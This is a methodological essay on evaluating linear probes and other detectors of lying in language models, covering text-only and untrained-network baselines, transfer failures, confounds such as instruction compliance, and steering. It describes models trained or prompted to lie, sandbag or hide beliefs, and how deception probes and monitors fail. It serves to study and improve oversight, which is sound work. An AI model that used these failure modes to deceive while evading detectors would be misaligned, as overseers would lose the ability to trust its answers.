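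Wording alone probably predicts the labels well in parts of *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two of its settings. In one, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive about a factual statement. If the models usually obey, the instruction nearly determines the label. In the other, fine-tuned models answer questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name, an evening time or a formal greeting. A text classifier with enough examples could learn the triggers without any information about whether the answer is false.

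The score that wording alone can reach is harder to guess for the insider-trading, role-play and sandbagging tests. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses GPT-4o to label each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and leaves out the ambiguous ones. Because GPT-4o labels the responses by reading them, a capable enough text classifier should be able to recover most of the labels. An n-gram classifier might be enough if deceptive responses share phrases, such as a denial of having had inside information. Leaving out the ambiguous responses probably raises both its score and the probe's.

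In Garg's terms, the GPT-4o judge's score in *Caught in the Act* is closer to an estimate of the ceiling than of the floor. A probe that scores lower than the judge may still detect much more than word counts could.

### Text-only floors and untrained baselines

A text-only classifier and an untrained network both estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the input. The classifier usually scores higher when words reveal the label. It has a separate feature for each word, so the other words in a long text don't obscure the informative one. In a random network, thousands of words share the same few thousand dimensions, and attention averages them together. This may be one reason the untrained model in Reblitz-Richardson's study did much worse on moral wording than a word-based classifier.

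The untrained model is the better baseline when the signal comes from something other than particular words. It receives the same texts in the same format as the trained model, with the same tokenizer, number of dimensions and method of combining tokens, and the researcher can search its layers in the same way. Its results therefore include any benefit that a probe gets from these choices.

| What reveals the label | Stricter baseline | Reason |
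|---|---|---|
| A few words in a long text | Text-only | Each word has its own feature |
| The order of two words, as in number comparisons | Text-only, with word pairs | Random attention mostly averages over positions |
| Length or position | Usually untrained | TF-IDF usually rescales texts to the same length and ignores position |
| A change to the activations that leaves the text as it was | Untrained | The text classifier stays at chance |
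| A lucky choice among many layers | Untrained | The search can be repeated on the random network |

The last two rows matter most for studies of a model's internal state, such as the introspection experiment by Rubin and colleagues. Researchers can close the gap for length by adding the token count to the text classifier's features.

Attention probes could raise the untrained baseline considerably. A probe on the last token of a random network reads roughly an average of the text, but an attention probe can learn to pick out the token "lawsuit" wherever it occurs, because the vector at that position still largely preserves the token's own embedding. McKenzie and colleagues' result would be more informative with an untrained-network baseline, since TF-IDF doesn't show how well their more flexible probe could do on random activations.

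A control with random weights doesn't always measure how well the wording alone predicts the label. Lee and Kondor fitted a linear map between the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B and a randomly initialized network on unlabeled texts, then used it to apply their Qwen probes to the random network. The AUROC for jailbreaking was 0.52, although TF-IDF reached 0.98 on the same task. The low score shows that the map failed to carry the probes over. They didn't train a new probe on the random network, and such a probe could score much higher.

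Text classifiers also need less compute than untrained networks and are easier to interpret. A TF-IDF classifier runs in seconds on a laptop, while collecting activations from a random 70-billion-parameter network takes as much compute as collecting them from the trained one. If the text classifier scores well, its coefficients show which words to remove from the dataset, whereas a high untrained baseline shows only that there is a problem.

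### Measuring what activations add

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose that half of the deceptive responses and half of the honest ones in a balanced dataset contain a phrase that gives away the label, and that the activations reveal the label only for the remaining responses. A text classifier gets the first group right and guesses on the second, for an accuracy of 75%. The probe gets the second group right and guesses on the first, so it also scores 75%. The difference is zero, even though the activations contain information that the text classifier lacks.

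Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to the probe as well. Let $B$ be the baseline's features and $h$ the activations. The usual comparison and the conditional one are

$$\mathrm{Perf}(h) - \mathrm{Perf}(B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where $[B;h]$ joins the two lists of features and the zeros are placeholders. In the example, a probe with both sets of features could reach 100%, so the conditional gain is 25 points. When performance is measured by the average log probability of the correct label, this gain estimates how much usable information the activations add for that kind of probe.

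Hewitt and colleagues used the method to explain why part-of-speech tags were easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second in Hewitt and Liang's control-task study. With the embedding layer as the baseline, the ordinary comparison gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the difference between the layers therefore came from information that was already in the embeddings and that the second layer had partly lost. In the transformer RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the information not available from the embeddings persisted much deeper into the network.

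The method can also confirm a negative result. For Othello-GPT, Garg used disc placement without flips as $B$. Adding the activations to $B$ changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001 when the labels were "black", "white" or "empty", and by 0.18 when they were "mine", "theirs" or "empty". The activations therefore contributed no accuracy beyond $B$ for the first set of labels, where the probe had scored low.

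Conditional gains should be compared with the largest gain possible. In Garg's experiment with noisy studies, the activations supplied about 95% of the possible gain both before and after the switch to noisier data. The gain for linear probes fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the drop alone does not show that the representation became worse.

For a deception probe, $B$ could be TF-IDF features, an untrained model's activations or both. With 10,000 n-grams and 4,096 activation dimensions, the combined probe could easily overfit a dataset of 1,000 responses, so adding the activations might even lower its score. Giving each set of features its own penalty, as Feghhi and colleagues did with brain recordings, could help. A researcher could also replace the n-grams with a single number, the text classifier's score on each example. That score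 has to come from a classifier that wasn't trained on the example, or the combined probe will give it too much weight and understate what the activations add.

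## Transfer, matched controls and interventions

A probe that scores far above its untrained baseline detects something the model learned in training, but that could be role-play, compliance with an instruction or the likelihood of a text instead of deception. In many datasets, all of these occur together with lying. Researchers can check what the probe detects by testing it on new data or by building examples that contain either lying or the suspected alternative, but not both. They can also change the model's activations to see whether its answers change.

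### Probes that fail on the next dataset

In a 2026 test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one deception dataset mostly failed on another. The three datasets came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and covered role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. The mean across the 30 transfer tests, six for each model, was 0.468.

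The average hides some large reversals. Probes trained on role-playing ranked the sandbagging transcripts backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 and standard errors of at most 0.016. The probes were clearly detecting a feature that correlated with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. That feature may have been format or style, since the role-playing transcripts are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to reverse them requires labels for the new dataset.

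An untrained baseline might have revealed part of the problem. Even the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 within the sandbagging dataset, which suggests a shortcut that a random network could also pick up. But a low score from an untrained network on role-playing would not have shown that the learned feature reverses elsewhere.

The small models were also given transcripts written by Llama-3.3-70B, so they weren't deceiving anyone themselves. The result doesn't contradict the findings for the original probe, which was trained on instruction pairs and transferred well to several tests on the 70B model.

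Probes on larger models can still fail in a similar way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statement, including logical claims and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROCs on sycophantic lies were only about 0.55.

For Llama-3.1-8B, part of this failure appeared only late in training. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model and 0.59 in the chat version. Comparing the chat model with an untrained one would not show this change, because the base and chat models are both already trained.

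### A shared direction may be a sum of separate ones

A model may have a general representation of truth even if probes trained on one dataset transfer poorly to others. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, it did well on every one. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for correct and incorrect answers to questions. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, and joint training raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

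But a joint probe can succeed without finding anything the datasets share. Suppose the honest and deceptive responses in one dataset differ by 4 standard deviations along a direction $a$, and those in a second dataset differ by the same amount along a perpendicular direction $b$. A probe on $a$ has an AUROC of 0.998 on the first dataset and 0.5 on the second. If the noise is equal in both directions, the responses in each dataset differ by $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ standard deviations along $a+b$. A probe on $a+b$ therefore has an AUROC of 0.98 on both datasets, even though it only adds two unrelated cues.

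Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. A joint probe on an untrained model could combine word cues in the same way, so the stronger test is to evaluate the joint probe on a dataset it never saw in training.

Fine-tuned lie detectors, like simple linear probes, can fail to transfer to new types of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Training on false claims of being unable to process ASCII text transferred to deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies. Noisy labels may explain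 part of the failure, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. System prompts told each model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie about trivia it knew. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

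For the two activation probes, some of this trend could come from the number of activation dimensions alone. More capable models tend to have more dimensions, and untrained networks with more dimensions often predicted brain data better. But dimensions can't explain all of the trend, because it also held for a classifier that always has 50 inputs, which measure the model's preference for "yes" over "no" on 50 unrelated questions.

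Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to lie without being told to. One type had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers discarded responses where the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, to make it more likely that the denial was a lie and not a learned reflex.

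The table compares prompted and trained lies by median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

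A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, scoring 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

The AUROC of the instruction-pair probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many trained lies above honest answers. Much of its loss in detection came from a threshold that was set on ordinary chat and no longer suited the new responses. Thresholds also affect the original result. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration discrepancy in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' released code. In their replication, correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

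A control experiment tested whether training caused the drop by giving the original model the same secret about gender in a system prompt. The instruction-pair probe was near chance there too, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning lowered its score on the trained one. An untrained baseline on the original prompted lies would not reveal either problem, however low its score.

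### True and false answers under the same prompt

If a dataset pairs every lie with a dishonest prompt, a probe can score well by recognizing the prompt. The role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues removes this cue by using the same prompt for a character's false answer and the ordinary assistant's correct one. They tested eight earlier probes this way, and also tested a version of one of them adapted to chat.

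They also built tests that set truth against a suspected confounder. In the compliance test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation. These are the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B:

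| Probe's training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

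In the compliance column, an AUROC of 0.105 means that the probe usually ranked wrong answers in the requested brackets as more truthful than correct answers in other brackets. Comparing the probe with an untrained model would not reveal this problem. The untrained model has never learned to follow instructions, so a probe that tracks compliance can beat that baseline as easily as one that tracks lying.

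The new probe was trained on simple factual statements, their negations, and questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. Those questions separate truth from compliance, so the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is expected. Its scores on the characters' answers, at least 0.900 in all three models tested, are better evidence because its training data contained no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a prompt.

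The opposite control keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes on the activations over these responses still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions. A probe can therefore score highly on instruction pairs by detecting which instruction the model received, even when the response contains nothing false.

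### The trace that fine-tuning leaves

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) compared two versions of each of five models, an "honest" one trained on correct answers and a "dishonest" one trained on plausible wrong answers. Both were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A probe trained to distinguish the two versions' activations had an AUROC above 0.9997 within the first three layers of four models, and reached 0.9997 at layer 23 of the fifth, Pythia-1.4B.

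As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random sets of examples unrelated to the honest–dishonest distinction. A probe separated these copies almost as well, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning alone can therefore account for a near-perfect score.

A trace like this can be tiny in any one dimension. If fine-tuning shifts each of 4,096 independent dimensions by a tenth of a standard deviation, a single dimension separates the two versions with an AUROC of only 0.53. A probe that combines them all sees a gap of

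$$0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$$

standard deviations, which is practically perfect separation. Real dimensions are correlated, so the actual gap would differ, but the shift doesn't need to have anything to do with honesty.

An untrained baseline would have missed the problem because it runs every text through the same random network, so the probe can use only differences between the texts. Zolfaghari did something similar with the original models before fine-tuning, and the best AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.84. A random network would probably score lower. Someone comparing that score with 1.000 would attribute the gap to a learned representation of honesty, although fine-tuning on unrelated data can produce the same separation. Using a different random network for each class wouldn't help, since a probe could easily tell the two networks apart regardless of the texts' content.

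Zolfaghari argues that the trace is largely distinct from the honesty signal, because the two directions had an average cosine below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because the honest–dishonest direction could be another such trace. Each pair of fine-tuned copies may differ along its own arbitrary direction, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A better test would repeat the honest and dishonest fine-tuning from new random seeds and apply the old probe to the new pair.

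In four models, the probe worked almost perfectly on a different set of exam questions, as expected if it was detecting a constant trace, but on reworded versions of the original questions its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 in all five models. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on surface phrasing. Alternatively, the rewording experiment may have used different fine-tuning settings, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and a probe fitted to the trace of one pair of models could then fail on another pair.

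Researchers can avoid the trace by running honest and dishonest answers through the same fine-tuned model. Cooney and colleagues did this, training and testing each detector within a single model.

### Moving activations along a truth direction

All these tests measure what a probe can read from the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two labeled examples of Spanish translations, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it for each true one. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements in the probe's training data gave the same probe output as the average activation for true ones.

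The outcome is $PD$, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements, the normalized indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{*} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD^-$ and $PD^+$ are the averages for false and true statements without intervention, and $PD^-_{*}$ is the average for false statements after it. If false statements start at −0.6, true ones at 0.6, and the intervention moves the false ones to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. At 1, the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. The formula for true statements is the mirror image.

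The table gives the effects for some of the directions, including one from text that was merely likely or unlikely, but none from translations.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
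| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

This is strong evidence that these activations affect the answer. It also shows that a decoding score is weak evidence of whether the model uses the decoded direction. In the 13B model, the logistic-regression and mass-mean probes classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects.

The result in the last row surprised Marks and Tegmark. They had trained this probe on text that made no factual claims and ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The probe was poor at classifying truth in general, yet its direction moved the 70B model's answers on false statements more than the direction from cities did. They suggest this happened because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translations, but leave the question open. Repeating the experiment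 on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, could help settle it.

The likelihood direction is also a useful baseline. The direction from cities and negated cities beat it by only 0.13 to 0.15 when turning false statements into true ones, but by 0.43 to 0.68 when turning true statements into false ones. The second result is much better evidence that the model uses something beyond plausibility.

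In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along mass-mean truth directions also switched models' true or false labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. These results come from the best combination of layer and steering strength, so a control direction should be tested across the same combinations.

An intervention that switches a label may barely change deceptive behavior. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the mass-mean direction for deception had the largest normalized effect, but a judge rating the model's behavior saw almost no change. Ying and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Their general truth direction was easy to decode, but steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased that preference, measured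 as a ratio of probabilities, by only about 5% on average.

### Interventions need baselines too

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can disrupt the model and change its answers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), pushing activations at right angles to a probe's direction flipped a noticeable share of answers, though pushing along the probe's direction flipped more. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because the right-angle pushes flipped fewer of their answers.

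*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares steering with a deception direction to steering with random directions. Without steering, a judge gave the model's fabrications an average deception score of 6.2. At strength 1, subtracting a direction taken from instructed deception lowered the score to 1.3, while six random directions gave scores from 4.1 to 10.5. At strength 1.5, the deception direction gave 3.7, inside the random range of 3.1 to 11.8. With only six random directions for comparison, the deception direction would have a 1 in 7 chance of scoring below all of them even if it were just another random one.

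Cho and colleagues report that steering Qwen2-7B along their correctness direction shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, and that random and perpendicular directions had no such effect.

Another simple check is to both add and subtract the direction, which should have opposite effects if it represents correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the two had similar effects, which depended on how much was added or subtracted and mostly involved the same few borderline questions.

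Researchers also have to read the text that steered models produce. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it to honest models removed the correct word from all eight answers, which looked like lying, but the models were producing incoherent fiction, such as "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". Subtracting the direction from deceptive runs never restored the truth. Zolfaghari's steering experiment also produced broken text and supports no conclusion either way.

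An untrained model is a useful baseline when researchers train the intervention itself, but not for simple steering. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They trained a reversible map to convert a model's activations into a form in which one part represents the order of the names. They then swapped that part between sentences, converted the result back, and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted.

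The predictions were almost always right with a flexible nonlinear map, even for Pythia models with random weights that couldn't do the task. The map had learned which activations would make the random network produce the right name. With linear maps, the predictions were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. A researcher who reports a trained intervention on a deception representation should therefore run the same training on a random network, because a flexible enough map can make a causal test succeed even when the network lacks the mechanism being tested for.

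## Whether the untrained baseline should be required

Testing an interpretability method on random weights began with image models. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied the test to methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's decision. It replaced the trained weights with random ones, either progressively through the whole network or one layer at a time, and compared the resulting maps. According to Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, many methods produced nearly the same maps for the random network as for the trained one, often close to the output of a simple edge detector.

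Two more recent papers recommend making such tests routine. Heap and colleagues do so for sparse autoencoders, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for every interpretability paper to state its null models, its uncertainty and the scope of its claim. Neither focuses on deception probes. Requiring an untrained baseline would go further than *The Dead Salmons*, which also accepts other kinds of null, including shuffled labels and partly trained checkpoints.

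### Arguments for a requirement

Chance is the wrong comparison when the text gives the label away, as *The Dead Salmons* argues. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, shows how far above chance probes on a random network can score. Probes on the residual stream of Pythia-1B were 94% accurate, and the same probes on a random version of the model were 84% accurate. If guessing gives 50%, the random network accounts for 34 of the 44 points above chance.

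But a text-only classifier can also expose a leaked label, so the argument supports having some baseline that uses the input, not necessarily an untrained network.

Whether to require the baseline also depends on how much computation it takes. *The Dead Salmons* points out that researchers don't have to retrain anything, that several nulls take at most one pass through the network, and that 20 random draws are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But the nulls on its list that take the least computation, such as shuffled labels and rotated activations, don't measure what training adds, and an untrained baseline needs new activations from every random network.

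By a rough estimate, this would still take little computing time. For 2,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each, 20 random versions of a 70-billion-parameter model would process 20 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that is $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about two and a half hours on a chip that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts, which would take about 77 times as long to process if they were the same length. They would also have to train a new probe for each random network. A smaller sample would reduce the computation, provided the trained model's probe uses the same sample.

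A fixed rule might also stop authors from choosing a baseline that is easy to beat, though there seems to be no study of whether such rules work. Some published papers do use easy baselines. Heidari and colleagues used random directions, and Hong and Quan used shuffled labels. Both baselines score near 0.5 even when the input reveals the label.

A rule that only requires an untrained model would let researchers pick the weakest one. Korznikov and colleagues followed a better practice by trying two ways of drawing the random directions for their autoencoder baselines and using whichever performed better. Garg recommends stating the comparison before looking at any probe scores and, where no single baseline is clearly right, reporting a series of baselines, each using more information than the last. These practices could do more to prevent comparisons against weak baselines than a rule that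 names one baseline.

### Arguments against

A text-only baseline is often stricter than an untrained network. Garg recommends reporting one with every probe score but does not oppose untrained baselines. In the sycophancy study by Baez and colleagues, a word-based classifier scored within 0.01 to 0.08 of the probes. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral wording, a similar classifier scored far above the untrained model.

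However, the text classifier misses some cues that an untrained network picks up, such as length. It also needs very little compute, so a researcher who can run the untrained baseline can easily report both.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the researcher randomizes the network. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue this in detail for saliency maps in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Some methods that did badly on the randomization test did better than competing methods when the researchers blurred parts of the image and checked whether the network's output changed as the map predicted.

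Binder and colleagues give two reasons. First, a map of meaningless noise passes the test easily because it has nothing in common with the map from the randomized network. Second, randomization can leave much of the network's behavior intact. When they randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, an image network in which skip connections carry information past each group of layers, the network's outputs still correlated with the original ones.

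The problem with noise doesn't apply to probes, because a probe that outputs noise scores 0.5 on held-out examples. Skip connections are still a problem, because the residual stream carries trained information past any single randomized block. A network with one random block is therefore a poor substitute for an untrained model. Randomizing every weight solves this, but the scale of the weights still has to be chosen, and Heap and colleagues suspect that scale explains much of the difference between their random networks.

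The random seed can also matter. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which looks for groups of attention heads that work together, used a control that disabled randomly chosen heads without changing the weights. In Pythia 1B, the original analysis used one random draw, which scored 36% against a baseline of 4%. Eight new draws averaged 8% and ranged from 0.7% to 28%. In OLMo 1B, the draws differed by only about one percentage point, so one would have been enough. A researcher has to try several draws to know which case applies.

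These problems are reasons to run several seeds and more than one kind of random network, and to report the strongest baseline, though the extra runs multiply the compute needed.

A random model that scores near chance may give readers false confidence. No one seems to have tested this either, but some results make it plausible. A probe that tracks compliance with instructions, like some that von Klinski and colleagues tested, could beat its untrained baseline by a wide margin without detecting any lies. Binder and colleagues warn against judging a method by randomization alone, and *The Dead Salmons* itself calls passing this kind of test "a low bar". The best protection is to limit the claim to what the baseline tests.

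Some researchers care more about detection than representation. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, propose judging deception probes by how much they improve monitoring, and compare them with a capable monitor that reads only the text. The original probe paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also reports how its probe performs as a monitor. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat.

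The natural alternative to such a probe is a language model that reads the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their best probes detected sabotage by AI agents slightly better than text monitors did, at a much lower cost. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of its lie-detection research, is less favorable to probes. It found that a small model acting as a judge worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models, while probe performance was "highly situational".

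*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows that the same control can weaken a claim about representation and support a detector. The study used a sparse autoencoder to detect changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations. A random dictionary of directions detected them about as well as the autoencoder's trained dictionary. The paper calls this "deflationary", because the detection isn't evidence about the trained features, but also "useful", because the detector works without a trained dictionary. The study tested only one random dictionary.

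In reply to the practical view, *The Dead Salmons* argues that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false findings if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. The baseline is also useful in practice. If a probe on a random network catches as many lies as the monitor does, the monitor probably relies on wording and could fail when a model words its lies differently. A paper that claims only to detect deception could reasonably test for this with new data and skip the untrained model, but new data is not enough for a paper that also claims to have found a representation of deception.

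Finally, exploratory work may not need a null at all. *The Dead Salmons* exempts it because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The exemption shouldn't cover a paper that presents a high probe score as a finding about what the model represents.

*The Dead Salmons* also responds to two broader objections. Some researchers expect better methods to fix the field's false findings without new statistics. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical. Others believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should recover. The paper argues that they still need evidence that singles out this algorithm. An untrained baseline can't provide that evidence, because many different learned algorithms could beat a random network.

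### Which control fits which claim

The strength of these arguments depends on what a paper claims. The table matches five common claims to the controls that test them.

| Claim about the label | Main control | Role of the untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable from the activations | Held-out examples and shuffled labels | None |
| Training made it easier to decode | Fully random networks from several seeds, with a text-only floor | Essential |
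| The layers compute it beyond what the embeddings provide | A probe on the trained embeddings, and random layers on top of those embeddings | Useful in the version that keeps the embeddings |
| It is specific to deception | Honest and deceptive answers under the same prompt, tests against compliance and likelihood, transfer to new datasets | Small |
| The model uses it | Interventions, with control directions | Only when researchers train the intervention |

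Only the claim about training strictly requires a fully untrained model. But many papers make this claim implicitly when they say that a model "has learned" or "has developed" a representation of honesty. Requiring the baseline seems justified for these papers.

The claim that a probe is specific to deception is the hardest to support, and it can fail before anyone runs a control. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that some "deception probes" effectively learn to detect lies from their training data. Such a probe has no examples from which to learn the difference between a lie and a misleading statement that is literally true.

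### A reporting protocol with invented numbers

The dataset and scores in this example are invented. Researchers ask a model 1,000 factual questions, each once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to deceive the user. They write 20 versions of each instruction. For the test set, they hold out 200 questions and four versions of each instruction. This grouped split prevents the probe from scoring higher by recognizing questions or instructions from its training data.

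Before looking at any scores, the researchers write down their claim that training made the instructed deception easier to decode. They also fix the layer, the pooling (how they combine activations from different tokens), the range of penalties for the probe, and the baselines. They use the same layer, pooling, probe tuning and data splits for the trained model and every random network. If they search for the best layer instead, they run the same search on each random network and choose its layer on validation data.

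Natarajan and colleagues give a good example of how to make this choice. They picked their best general-purpose probe using 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples held out from each of three evaluation datasets. They also report an upper limit, which they found by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A baseline for that upper limit would need to pick the best probe for the random networks in the same way.

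The text-only classifier reads the whole transcript, including the system prompt. The untrained baseline uses 20 fully random networks. In this example, the probe on the trained model has an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the text classifier and an average of 0.85 for the random networks.

| Reference point | Score | Probe's lead | Share of the gap to 1 that the probe closes |
|---|---|---|---|
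| Chance | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Average of 20 untrained models | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Text-only floor | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

With the ceiling at 1, the probe closes 0.08 of the 0.12 gap above the text-only floor, or 0.67 of it. A paper that compared the probe only with chance would report a lead almost six times as large as its lead over the text classifier.

If none of the 20 random networks reaches 0.96, the Monte Carlo p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest possible with 20 networks. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. The paper should say that 0.048 is the minimum, so that readers don't mistake it for a borderline result.

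A paper should also give the p-value less prominence than the trained model's leads over random networks. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study of how well language models predict brain responses, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". A permutation null made by shuffling the labels simulates labels that have no connection to the text. Random networks aren't equivalent to a trained model that learned nothing about deception, because training changes many other things too. A low p-value shows that the trained model differs from random networks, which few people would doubt, so the size of the difference is more informative.

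The leads also need error estimates. With 200 honest and 200 deceptive test responses, the lead of 0.08 over the text classifier has a standard error of about 0.02 if the errors in the two scores are independent. With 50 of each, the standard error would be about 0.04, and the lead would be hard to distinguish from zero. The errors are probably correlated, because both classifiers score the same responses. Resampling whole questions would give a better estimate of the standard error.

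From these numbers, the researchers could report that training made the label easier to decode and that the probe relies on more than simple word patterns. They couldn't yet say that the probe detects deception, because the label marks which instruction the model received. The probe may be detecting that instruction even when the answer is true.

### A precedent from EEG research

A protocol of this kind already exists for electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have pretrained large networks on EEG recordings and claim that the learned features help with diagnosis. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five of these networks by training simple classifiers on their activations, much as safety researchers probe language models.

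The protocol has four conditions, which a claimed advantage must meet in order:

1. The pretrained network beats the strongest features that researchers designed by hand.
2. The lead is clearly above zero once its uncertainty is taken into account.
3. The network's pretraining data don't overlap with the test data or a closely related source.
4. The pretrained network beats a random version of itself, and its probe beats the same probe on shuffled labels.

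Once a claim fails one condition, researchers can skip the later controls. Zare formulated the conditions only after running the analyses.

For the random baseline, Zare gave two of the networks, REVE and BIOT, new random weights and kept the inputs, data splits and probe the same.

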